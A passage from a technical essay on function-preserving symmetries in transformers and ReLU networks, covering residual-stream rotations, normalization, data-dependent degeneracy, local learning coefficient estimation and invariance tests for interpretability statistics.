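which is itself a rotation combined with a change of scale. Each pair keeps two free numbers, so a head with 64-dimensional queries has 64 free dimensions on the query-key side instead of 4,096. RoPE doesn't touch the values, so the other 4,096 remain.

Tran and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, an attention layer with RoPE has no other parameter symmetries. They suggest this helps explain RoPE's popularity, because the same number of weights can then express more functions. I doubt the effect is large, because in a network the size of GPT-2 small, RoPE would remove about 581,000 redundant dimensions, or half a per cent of the parameters.

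Even with RoPE, the lengths of keys and the angles between them aren't meaningful, because you can still multiply one pair of query coordinates by 10 and divide the matching key coordinates by 10 without changing the attention scores. The rescaling changes how much that pair contributes to a key's length and to its angle with other keys.

In some models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which further reduces the freedom to change basis. All the heads in such a group must share the same change of basis for the values (Bento and Seabra, 2026, *Gauge Quant*). With 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values, a layer has 8 independent choices of M instead of 32. Heads can swap positions only within their group, or as part of a swap of whole groups.

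### One rotation for the whole residual stream

The changes so far stay within a layer, but a simplified transformer also allows changes between layers. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2025 result about stacks of attention layers with no softmax (the function that turns scores into attention weights), where each layer's output is the next layer's whole input. You can multiply the value matrix of one layer by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the query and key matrices of the next, so the basis at each boundary between layers can be chosen independently.

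In a real transformer, all the layers have to use the same basis for the residual stream, because they all add their outputs to it and you can't add two vectors written in different bases. If one layer switches to a new basis, all the others have to switch to it too.

Suppose we want to replace every residual-stream vector x with Ux, where U is a rotation. (I use "rotation" for any orthogonal matrix, meaning one with U^T U = I. This includes reflections.) The weights have to change as follows:

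- Matrices that write to the stream change from W to UW. These are the token and position embeddings, the output matrix W_O of every head, and the output matrix of every MLP layer (the ordinary hidden layers between attention layers). The biases added to the stream change from b to Ub.
- Matrices that read from the stream change from W to WU^T. These are W_Q, W_K and W_V in every head, the input matrix of every MLP layer, and the final matrix that turns the stream into next-token scores.

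A matrix that reads from the stream now computes WU^T Ux = Wx, so the queries, keys, values and MLP neurons have exactly the same values as in the original network. Each layer now writes a rotated version of its original output, and Ux + Uy = U(x + y), so the stream stays rotated until the final matrix undoes the rotation.

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits this observation to Ashkboos and colleagues, who used it in SliceGPT (2024), a method for shrinking trained language models. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) works through a whole transformer block in which the stream and the heads are rotated separately and the MLP neurons are reordered. In *ARO* (2026), Gong, Zazo and colleagues use the coupling in training, with an optimizer that can share one rotation across layers.

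### What normalization allows

The last subsection used a rotation U, but any invertible matrix would have worked with U⁻¹ in place of U^T. The restriction to rotations comes from normalization. The network rescales the stream vector to a standard size before it enters each attention or MLP layer, so applying U before the rescaling must give the same result as applying it after.

RMSNorm, the usual normalization in recent language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotations preserve. So without the gains, RMSNorm(Ux) = U RMSNorm(x) for any rotation U, as *GLF-Q* (2026) shows for a vision transformer.

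The gains stretch the vector along particular axes, which prevents arbitrary rotations of the residual stream. But multiplying by the gains and then by a weight matrix W is the same as multiplying once by W diag(γ), where diag(γ) is the diagonal matrix of gains. You can therefore fold the gains into the matrices that read from the stream and set the gains to 1 without changing the function. Any rotation of the stream can then be offset by changing the weights.

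LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. This removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation commutes with this step only if it preserves or reverses that direction.

We can check this in two dimensions with the vector (1, 7) and a rotation of about 53 degrees, which sends it to (−5, 5). If the rotation commutes with the normalization, the last two columns of the table should agree.

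| | Normalize (1, 7) | Then rotate | Rotate first, then normalize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSNorm without gains | (0.2, 1.4) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| RMSNorm with gains of 2 and 1 | (0.4, 1.4) | (−0.88, 1.16) | (−2, 1) |
| LayerNorm without gains | (−1, 1) | (−1.4, −0.2) | (−1, 1) |

Turning a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model restores all the rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes LayerNorm as a centering matrix, which subtracts the mean, followed by RMSNorm. Neighbouring layers can absorb the centering matrix. If every layer subtracts the mean from its output, the stream always has mean zero and the normalization no longer has to subtract it. However, the resulting model has a different architecture, and you can't put LayerNorm back after a general rotation because the stream no longer has mean zero.

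According to the same paper, the change of basis can also widen the stream. A matrix with more rows than columns works if its columns are perpendicular and of length 1, so a network with a stream of any greater width can compute the same function.

### Leaving the gains in place

People often work with a model's weights as the developer published them, with the gains still separate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which rotations are still possible in that case. After a rotation U, the gains would have to be U diag(γ) U^T, and this matrix must also be diagonal because the published format has room for only one gain per coordinate. If the gains all differ, only signed permutations meet this condition. These reorder the coordinates and can flip the sign of any of them. A sign flip is harmless because it changes neither the root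 mean square nor the effect of multiplying by a gain.

Two coordinates could still mix if their gains were equal in every normalization layer. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five published models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families and found none, although up to 345 coordinates within a single layer shared their gain with another coordinate.

LayerNorm allows fewer changes of basis, because flipping the sign of one coordinate changes the mean. You can reorder the coordinates or flip all the signs at once, but you can't flip signs independently. Sweeney checked both rules numerically. Random changes that followed them altered the output scores of seven models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2 altered its output scores by about 106.

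The two sets of results are consistent, although one allows every rotation of an RMSNorm model and the other only signed permutations. Sweeney's theorem gives the smaller set because it covers changes of the stream's coordinates that keep the gains as a separate list, and he says explicitly that it doesn't settle which weight settings compute the same function. Folding the gains doesn't change the function, so the larger set of rotations is the one that matters for a claim about how the network computes its outputs.

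### Which axes the architecture singles out

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training treats differently from rotated versions of those axes. We can now say where a transformer's architecture creates one.

| Place in the network | Changes that preserve the function | What the architecture singles out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP neurons | reordering, plus some rescaling in gated layers | each neuron's axis |
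| Residual stream with RMSNorm | any rotation, after folding the gains | nothing |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | rotations that keep the all-ones direction, after folding the gains | one direction |
| Queries and keys without RoPE | any invertible matrix | nothing |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | rotation and scaling within each pair | the pairs |
| Values | any invertible matrix | nothing |

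Bento and Seabra's work on quantization shows the difference in practice. Quantization stores weights and activations with fewer bits, and it works badly when a few coordinates have extreme values. A rotation can spread these values out. For a head's values, you can build the rotation into W_V and W_O, so it adds no computation when the network runs. For the MLP neurons, you can build the inverse rotation into the output matrix, but the rotation itself can't move back through the nonlinearity, so the network has to compute it on every run. This made the MLP layers 3 to 5 per cent slower in their tests.

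Their results also show that weight settings that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can perform differently once the weights are rounded. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. LLaMA-2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters, scored 4.08 with or without their rotations at ordinary precision. With weights rounded to 4 bits, and after the same amount of extra training, it scored 5.45 with the rotations and 13.22 without them. They used a single passage of 2,048 tokens, so the exact figures may not hold up. But someone who wants to know how a network responds to rounding has a reason to care which equivalent setting it uses.

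Training can also favour some axes of the residual stream even though the architecture doesn't. The evidence for this is discussed in a later section.

### A per-layer theorem and what it holds fixed

*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) claims to list every symmetry of architectures including GPT-2, BERT, LLaMA and Qwen. For standard attention, the list for each layer contains one invertible matrix per head between queries and keys, another between values and outputs, and reorderings of the heads. With RoPE, the query-key matrices must commute with the position rotations. The companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026), gives the same drop from d² to d dimensions for a head of dimension d. The list for the whole model then consists of every combination of its layers' symmetries.

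The theorem holds for generic weights, meaning that the query, key, value and output matrices have full column rank and the heads satisfy a condition called head-wise attention controllability. This condition presumably means that suitable inputs can steer each head's attention separately from the others'. Wang and Wang's proof shows that two equivalent settings must have the same attention weights, up to a reordering of heads, and that the query-key and value-output changes are independent of each other.

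However, per-layer changes can't combine to produce a rotation of the residual stream, because a rotation changes the token embeddings, which changes inside the heads don't affect. Sweeney's reorderings of the stream's coordinates also aren't on the list, though they preserve GPT-2's function even with the gains in place. Wang and Wang's own count also suggests that the list omits changes to the stream. They report more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a 110-million-parameter transformer. With the usual design at that size, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and 64 dimensions per head, the heads alone account for 1.18 million.

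I read the theorem as holding the basis of the residual stream fixed and identifying which changes to the weights preserve each layer's effect on the stream. On that reading, it is consistent with everything above, but "complete" applies only to the attention layers. Tran and colleagues write that they know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

Wang and Wang also tested pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes on their list preserved the outputs to machine precision, and changes that broke their rules caused large errors. They take these results as evidence that the list is complete. The tests confirm that the listed changes preserve the outputs, but they can't rule out other changes that weren't tested, such as the coupled rotation.

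### Counting the freedom in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 dimensions. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, one for each pair of axes. LayerNorm removes the all-ones direction, which leaves 767 dimensions to rotate in.

| Source of freedom | Calculation | Dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query-key bases | 12 layers × 12 heads × 64² | 589,824 |
| Value-output bases | 12 layers × 12 heads × 64² | 589,824 |
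| Rotation of the residual stream | 767 × 766 / 2 | 293,761 |
| Total | | 1,473,409 |

The total is about 1.2 per cent of the model's 124 million parameters. Reordering heads or MLP neurons adds nothing to it, because they can't be reordered gradually.

The figure for the residual stream needs a qualification. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token. Folding the final LayerNorm's gains into the scoring matrix makes it differ from the embedding matrix, so the two must be stored separately. The model then has 163 million parameters, and the share is 0.9 per cent.

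The table also leaves out some smaller freedoms. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes rescaling each LayerNorm gain and compensating in the weights that follow it, which adds 18,432 dimensions over the 24 LayerNorms that feed attention and MLP layers. The key and value biases add another 18,432. In GPT-2, a key bias adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output. A value bias adds a constant to the head's output, which the output bias can supply instead. Anything that an attention or MLP layer adds along the all-ones direction is also free, since LayerNorm removes it from the input to every later layer.

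These symmetries account for a smaller share of the parameters in larger models. In the layers of a GPT-2-style transformer, the share from the heads is roughly the head dimension divided by six times the width of the residual stream, and designers usually widen the stream faster than the heads. A single rotation of the residual stream applies to all the layers, so its share also falls as layers are added. For the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.7 per cent of 1.56 billion parameters.

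A symmetry with few degrees of freedom can still change nearly every weight. A rotation of the plane has only one degree of freedom, yet it changes both coordinates of almost every point. Similarly, a typical rotation of GPT-2's residual stream replaces every coordinate with a mixture of all 768, in which each old coordinate has a coefficient of around 0.04. This changes nearly all of the model's 124 million weights without changing its outputs, so it would be wrong to conclude that 99 per cent of them are safe to interpret.

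Claims such as "coordinate 300 of the residual stream carries the language of the text" and "this MLP neuron reads mainly from coordinate 17" therefore depend on the choice of basis. The claim that an MLP neuron switches on for French text does not, because rotating the stream leaves the neuron's value unchanged on every input.

Even a small mismatch between bases can ruin the transfer of weights from one copy of a network to another. Sweeney trained a LoRA update that taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify the sentiment of film reviews with 94.5 per cent accuracy. He then made an equivalent copy of the model by reordering the coordinates of its residual stream and flipping some of their signs. When he applied the same changes to the update, the copy scored 94.4 per cent, but when he left out the sign flips, it scored 52.3 per cent, about the same as the model with no update.

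## Weights that are free only on the data the network sees

The freedoms described so far come mostly from the architecture and preserve the output on every possible input. A trained network's weights can usually also change in ways that preserve the output only on the inputs the network actually receives. These changes depend on what the network has learned and on the data, so the architecture alone doesn't determine them.

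Take the running example, f(x) = 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1), and suppose that every input is 2 or above. Both neurons are then always on, and the network computes 6x + (x − 1) = 7x − 1. Call the neurons' input weights w₁ and w₂, their biases b₁ and b₂, and their output weights v₁ and v₂, and leave the output bias at zero for now. As long as both neurons stay on, only two combinations of these six parameters affect the output:

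v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ = 7 (the slope)

v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ = −1 (the intercept)

The six parameters must satisfy two constraints, so four directions are free. Two of these come from rescaling the neurons, and the other two come from mixing them, which ReLU normally prevents. For example, we can add the first neuron's weighted sum to the second neuron's and lower the first neuron's output weight by 1 to compensate. We can also have one neuron do the whole computation and disconnect the other.

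| Network | Connected neurons switch on at | f(0.25) | f(2) | f(3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1) | 0 and 1 | 1.5 | 13 | 20 |
| 2 ReLU(2x) + ReLU(3x − 1) | 0 and 1/3 | 1 | 13 | 20 |
| ReLU(7x − 1) + 0 ReLU(x − 1) | 1/7 | 0.75 | 13 | 20 |

When we required equivalent networks to agree on all inputs, each had a neuron that switched on at x = 1. If they only have to agree on inputs of 2 and above, some have no such neuron.

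The extra freedom vanishes when the data again includes inputs between 0 and 1. Only the first neuron is on in that range, so an input of 0.5 adds the constraint v₁(0.5w₁ + b₁) = 3, and an input of 0.25 adds another. Further inputs between 0 and 1 add no new constraints, because two points already fix a line. The six parameters are now subject to four constraints, which leaves two free directions, the rescalings.

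Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove a general version of this count for deep ReLU networks. For a fixed set of inputs and almost any weights, the nearby settings with the same outputs form a smooth surface. Its dimension is the number of parameters minus the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the outputs. Almost everywhere, this number depends only on which neurons are on for which inputs. They illustrate it with a single neuron, v ReLU(wx + b) + d, on the inputs 0, 1 and 2:

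| Inputs at which the neuron is on | Functional dimension | Free directions, out of four parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 3 |
| one | 2 | 2 |
| two | 3 | 1 |
| all three | 2 | 2 |

The data constrain the neuron most when it switches on or off between inputs and is active on two of them. A neuron that is always on is a linear function, and its bias has the same effect as the output bias d.

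Their MNIST experiments show the same effect in larger networks. A network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons has 25,720 parameters. Rescaling makes 90 of them redundant, so the functional dimension can be at most 25,630. With 20,000 inputs of random noise, it was at that maximum early in training and had fallen only to 24,769 by the end. It was lower on the digit images. In networks of up to about 21,000 parameters, 6,000 training images and 20,000 test images gave nearly the same value, so more images of digits would probably not have determined the weights. Adding strong noise to the training images brought the functional dimension close to the maximum. In networks with 50 or 60 neurons per layer, replacing some of the labels with random ones also raised it, which suggests that the freedom in the weights depends on the task as well as the inputs.

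In *Symmetry Discovery in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues formally define data-dependent symmetries and derive equations for small steps along them, so that a program can search for these symmetries in different architectures. They also prove that symmetries of a small subnetwork can extend to the larger network that contains it.

### Three sources of free directions

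Bushnaq and colleagues trace this kind of freedom to three features of a network's internals: linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and synchronized neurons. They start from the average squared change in the outputs, which they call the behavioural loss:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

where θ* is the original setting and the sum runs over the n inputs x in the data. Suppose we move the weights by a small step u. Output k on input x changes by approximately g_k(x)·u, where g_k(x) is the gradient, the list of that output's derivatives with respect to every weight. The behavioural loss is therefore approximately

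(1/n) Σ (g_k(x)·u)²,

summed over inputs and outputs. Its matrix of second derivatives at θ*, the Hessian, is

H = (2/n) Σ g_k(x) g_k(x)^T.

This is a Gram matrix, in which each entry is the inner product of two weights' effects on the outputs across the data. The curvature along a step u is a sum of the squares of g_k(x)·u, so it is zero exactly when g_k(x)·u = 0 for every output k and every input x in the data. Each nonzero step that meets this condition corresponds to a linear dependence among the weights' effects.

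For a weight W_ij from neuron j to neuron i in the next layer, the chain rule splits the effect into two factors:

∂f_k/∂W_ij = (∂f_k/∂p_i) × h_j.

Here h_j is neuron j's activation and p_i is neuron i's weighted sum before the nonlinearity. Dependence in either factor produces free directions.

Suppose the activations in a layer satisfy Σ c_j h_j(x) = 0 on every input in the data, where the c_j are not all zero. Adding t·c_j to each weight W_ij then changes p_i, the preactivation of neuron i in the next layer, by t Σ c_j h_j(x) = 0 for any t. We can do this separately for every neuron i, so each independent relation gives as many free directions as the next layer has neurons. If a layer of 100 neurons has activations that span only 90 dimensions and feeds a layer of 50, then 10 × 50 = 500 directions are free.

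A bias counts as a weight on an activation that is always 1. In the running example on inputs of 2 and above, the activations 2x, x − 1 and 1 satisfy 2x − 2(x − 1) − 2 = 0. If we now let the output bias vary as well, this gives a fifth free direction, and

4 ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 2

also equals 7x − 1 on the data. The second neuron's output weight has gone from 1 to −1. Someone who described the neuron as raising the output in one network and lowering it in the other would be right about each set of weights, but the difference has no effect on any output in the data.

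Dependence among the gradients works in the opposite direction through the network. If Σ c_i ∂f_k/∂p_i = 0 on all the data, adding t·c_i to the weights from one earlier neuron j changes the p_i in ways that cancel in the output. This gives one free direction for each neuron in the earlier layer, plus one for the biases. In the running example, the derivatives of the output with respect to the two weighted sums are 3 and 1. Raising the first sum by some amount and lowering the second by three times as much cancels, as in

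3 ReLU(2.1x) + ReLU(0.7x − 1) = 7x − 1.

This time we can't go as far as we like, because raising w₁ by more than 1/6 switches off the second neuron at x = 2, and its derivative there drops to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that the loss may still rise along a direction of this kind through higher-order terms, even though the curvature is zero.

The third source is synchronized neurons, which are ReLU neurons in one layer that are on and off for exactly the same inputs in the data. For each input, ReLU either leaves the whole group unchanged or sets it all to zero. Mixing the group's weighted sums with an invertible matrix therefore gives the same result before the ReLU as after it, provided that the mixed neurons still switch together with the originals. The inverse matrix in the output weights then undoes the mixing. For s neurons the matrix has s² entries, so the group has s² free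 directions if its weighted sums are linearly independent on the data. Rescaling accounts for s of them. The other s² − s are new, which makes two for the pair in the running example and 90 for a group of ten.

Exact synchronization needs a nonlinearity made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. A GELU neuron is nearly linear when its weighted sum is large and positive, so in most language models the MLP neurons can be synchronized only approximately. Attention heads can have a similar freedom that is exact. If two heads in a layer give the same attention weights throughout the data, their combined output can be split between them in any way, just as it can for heads with the same query-key product. Bushnaq and colleagues count 2d² extra free directions for such a pair, where d is the head dimension. For two heads of GPT-2 small that always attended to the previous token, that would be 8,192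 directions, in addition to the 8,192 from the usual choice of basis for values. An account that assigned one kind of information to the first head and another kind to the second could then depend on an arbitrary split.

These counts can't just be added, because the same direction can be counted twice. In the running example with its output bias, dependent activations give one free direction, dependent gradients give two and synchronization gives four. The sum is seven, which would make every parameter direction free, but the slope and intercept still matter. The true number is five, because the two directions from dependent gradients are already among the four from synchronization. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for some overlaps of this kind, and they describe the three sources as a starting point, not a complete list.

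Real networks rarely have exact dependence, but near-dependence has a similar effect. Suppose activations vary along some direction by only 0.001 in root mean square. Changing a weight on this direction by 10 then changes the next neuron's weighted sum by 0.01. If that sum affects the output one for one, this adds about 0.0001 to the behavioural loss. A weight of 10 on this direction therefore looks important but barely affects the output on this data, though it could matter a great deal on new inputs that vary more along the direction. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, tends to shrink such weights. They also use the dependences to build a representation with fewer connections, the interaction basis, which a later section describes.

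### Why the training loss is the wrong yardstick

A network's behaviour can change along a direction in which its training loss stays constant, so looking for such directions, though simpler, isn't enough. A network that errs by 3 on one example and by 4 on another has a total squared error of 25, and so does a network that errs by 5 on the first and is exactly right on the second. An explanation of how a network computes its outputs has to treat these as different functions. The behavioural loss distinguishes them because it compares the networks' outputs with each other and ignores the correct answers.

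The behavioural loss also has a minimum at θ*, because it is zero when the original network is compared with itself. The training loss often has no minimum there, because developers usually stop training before it has settled. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared difference with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

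### Counting parameters by volume

The rank of the Hessian, which is the number of independent directions with non-zero curvature, is a natural count of the parameters that matter, but it can be wrong. A more general count comes from singular learning theory, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

The idea is to measure how fast the set of nearly equivalent settings shrinks as we lower the tolerance ε on the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near θ* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If the loss is quadratic in N parameters, each parameter can move by a distance proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(N/2). A free parameter can move equally far at any tolerance and contributes nothing to the exponent. With N_free free parameters, the volume is therefore proportional to ε^λ, with

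λ = (N − N_free)/2.

In general, as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it, λ is the exponent in

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

as ε goes to zero. Here c is a constant, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is 1 in simple cases. They call λ the local learning coefficient. It is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves.

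With the output bias fixed again, the running example has six parameters. On inputs of 2 and above, four directions are free, so λ = 1. If the data also include 0.25 and 0.5, two directions are free and λ = 2. Cutting a small tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the volume by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Architectural symmetries alone also lower λ. For networks with polynomial nonlinearities, Graziani (2026) shows in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* that at certain points λ equals half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group. At these points, all the freedom in the weights comes from the architecture. Where λ is below that value, the additional freedom must come from the trained solution or the data.

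### Where curvature gives the wrong count

The smallest example in which the Hessian fails has two weights in a row. Let the network compute w₁w₂x, with both weights at zero, on data where x² averages 1. The behavioural loss is

L = w₁²w₂².

All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the Hessian has rank 0. Either weight can move away from zero alone without changing the output, but moving both changes it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the rank that neither weight matters.

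To find λ, we need the area in which w₁²w₂² < ε, or |w₁w₂| < √ε. This region is a cross with arms along the two axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The exponent of ε is ½, so λ = ½ and 2λ = 1. A count of 1 makes sense because everywhere on the cross except its centre, one weight is free and the other has to stay at zero. The logarithm means that the multiplicity is 2. Half the rank of the Hessian is only a lower bound on λ.

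Hessian rank also doesn't distinguish a free direction from one along which the loss rises slowly, for example as w⁴. A weight with a loss of w⁴ can move by ε^(1/4) before the loss rises by ε, so it has λ = ¼ and counts as half a parameter. 2λ measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. It can be a fraction, so it isn't a count of weights that someone could list.

### The effective parameter count at a tolerance

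The definition of λ takes the tolerance all the way to zero. At that limit, a weight with a tiny effect counts in full, even if its effect is only noise left over from unfinished training. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore keep the tolerance finite and use the slope of the volume at that point:

λ_B(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε, with V(ε) measured on the behavioural loss.

The effective parameter count at tolerance ε is N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε). One conjecture is that a description of the network with no redundant parameters would need this many parameters to capture its behaviour to within ε.

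They illustrate the effect of the tolerance with one weight and the loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴,

where c is small. The two terms are equal when |w| = c, and each is then c⁴. So the behaviour changes around a loss of c⁴:

- Well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates. The weight can range from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so V ≈ 2ε^(1/4), λ = ¼ and the effective count is ½.
- Well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates. The weight can range from −√ε/c to √ε/c, so V ≈ 2√ε/c, λ = ½ and the effective count is 1.

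(The text of Bushnaq and colleagues' paper puts the crossover at c^(1/4) and divides the second volume by c² instead of c. With c = 0.1, that would put the crossover at a loss of about 0.56, when it is really near 0.0001.)

Both examples have an effective count of 1 in the limit, but they approach it differently:

| Tolerance ε | Effective count for w₁²w₂² | Effective count for c²w² + w⁴, with c = 0.1 |
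| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

Choosing the tolerance is the main difficulty. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that it should depend on the question. For example, someone comparing several training runs on the same task might set it near the variation between runs.

Because the behavioural loss is an average, the tolerance also determines which rare inputs matter. Suppose one input in 1,000 is 0.5 and the others are 2 or above. Replacing the running example with the single neuron ReLU(7x − 1) changes the output at 0.5 from 3 to 2.5, which adds 0.25/1,000 = 0.00025 to the loss. The two networks are therefore equivalent at a tolerance of 0.001 but not at 0.0001. If the rare input is the one we care about, such as a request that triggers dangerous behaviour, a network that counts as equivalent under a seemingly strict tolerance could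 lack the part we need to explain. Weighting the data towards such inputs would help, but only for inputs that somebody has thought of.

### Estimating the coefficient in a real network

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by making random changes to the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. They sample weight settings w near the trained setting w* with probability proportional to

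exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss on n training examples, β = 1/log n, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

The method works because, near a quadratic minimum, this kind of sampling adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss for each parameter that affects the loss, and nothing for a free parameter. The steepness of the curve doesn't change this amount, because samples stay closer to the minimum where the curve is steeper. Multiplying the total added loss by nβ gives half the number of parameters that affect the loss, which is the correct value. A direction along which the loss is quartic contributes ¼ instead of ½.

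To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues take ordinary training steps on small batches of data and add random noise and the pull towards w* to each step. Drawing one sample takes about as much computation as one training step. They tested the method on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known, and report accurate results for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. The coefficient can therefore distinguish networks whose training losses are almost the same.

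Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate during training. They split the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters into five stages, using the points where the estimate levelled off as boundaries, then checked what else had changed. In the first stage the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth it formed an induction circuit, in which one head attends to the previous token and another uses the result to continue a sequence that has appeared before. A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters and trained on linear regression problems, also went through stages, most of which matched changes in its behaviour. Statistics of the Hessian did not show clear boundaries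 between these stages.

Their reason for expecting stages comes from Bayesian statistics. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner favours the group of solutions with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ log n.

If a more complex solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a coefficient higher by 5, a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler solution until n reaches about 54,500, then switches to the complex one. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning and calls the validation of this work on training stages preliminary. Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the coefficient often coincide with changes in the model in two small transformers. Their results don't identify which weights are free, which someone reading a particular circuit would need to know.

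### How far to trust the estimates

Even at a true minimum, the estimate of λ depends on settings that are not part of λ's definition. The sampled weights have an average loss λ/(nβ) above the minimum, which acts as a built-in tolerance. With a million examples and a coefficient of 1,000, this tolerance is about 0.014. At the same n, a network with a higher coefficient is measured at a looser tolerance.

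The pull towards w* matters too. Near a quadratic minimum, a direction with curvature h contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. A direction whose curvature is far below γ/(nβ) therefore looks free, even if it isn't. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the compromise: the samples have to spread widely enough to cover the minimum without reaching other minima nearby.

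This also means the estimate can change under a symmetry, although Lau and colleagues prove that the true coefficient doesn't change under any smooth, invertible change of variables. Suppose the running example had only its first neuron, with the bias fixed at zero and positive inputs whose squares average 1. With an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 3, the loss has nonzero curvature in only one direction, where it is 2(2² + 3²) = 26. Rescaling the weights to 20 and 0.3 raises that curvature to about 800. If γ/(nβ) is 26, the formula gives 0.25 before rescaling and 0.48 after, while the true coefficient is ½ in both cases.

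The problem is worse away from a minimum, because the samples can have a lower loss than w* and the estimate can come out negative. Hoogland and colleagues needed estimates throughout training, and got stable ones by using a strong enough pull. But by the formula above, a stronger pull also hides more of the shallow directions. Measuring the behavioural loss instead would guarantee a minimum at w*, though one would still have to choose the tolerance and pull.

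Other work tries to avoid or check the sampling. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses KL divergence to measure the volume of similar networks. This works far from a minimum of the training loss without an artificial pull and needs only a few samples. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the usual sampler has no guarantee of convergence and can take a lot of work to tune when the right answer is unknown. Its own method is exact but works only for models with two parameters.

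Exact results for networks are also limited to simple cases. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives formulas for shallow networks with a quadratic nonlinearity, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth nonlinearities such as tanh. No value is known for a language model, so an estimate can't be checked against one. A difference between two estimates made with the same settings is easier to defend than a claim that a network has a particular number of effective parameters.

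## Measurements that change when the function does not

The last section described an estimate that can change when you rescale a neuron, even though the true value cannot. Many statistics computed from a network's weights or activations have the same defect. You can easily check for it by applying a transformation that preserves the network's function and computing the statistic again. A statistic T of the parameters θ passes if T(φ(θ)) = T(θ) for every such transformation φ that the architecture allows.

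*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) calls this a necessary condition for interpreting a statistic as a property of a model's function. The transformation keeps the inputs and outputs the same, so any change in T must come from the choice of weights or coordinates.

In the running example, the sum of the first neuron's squared weights fails the test. Rescaling the weights from 2 and 3 to 20 and 0.3 raises the sum from 13 to about 400 but leaves the product of the weights unchanged.

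A statistic that fails the invariance test can still describe the particular weights, such as how much rounding them changes the network's output. It can also track the function among trained networks, if training tends to pick similar settings from each orbit. Passing the test does not show that a statistic is meaningful, since a statistic that equals 7 for every network also passes. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) likewise treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient for a measure meant to predict performance on new data.

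### Flat and sharp minima

The best-known use of the test concerns the shape of the loss around a trained network. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. Since the 1990s, researchers have suggested that networks at flat minima do better on new data, partly because their weights need fewer digits to specify.

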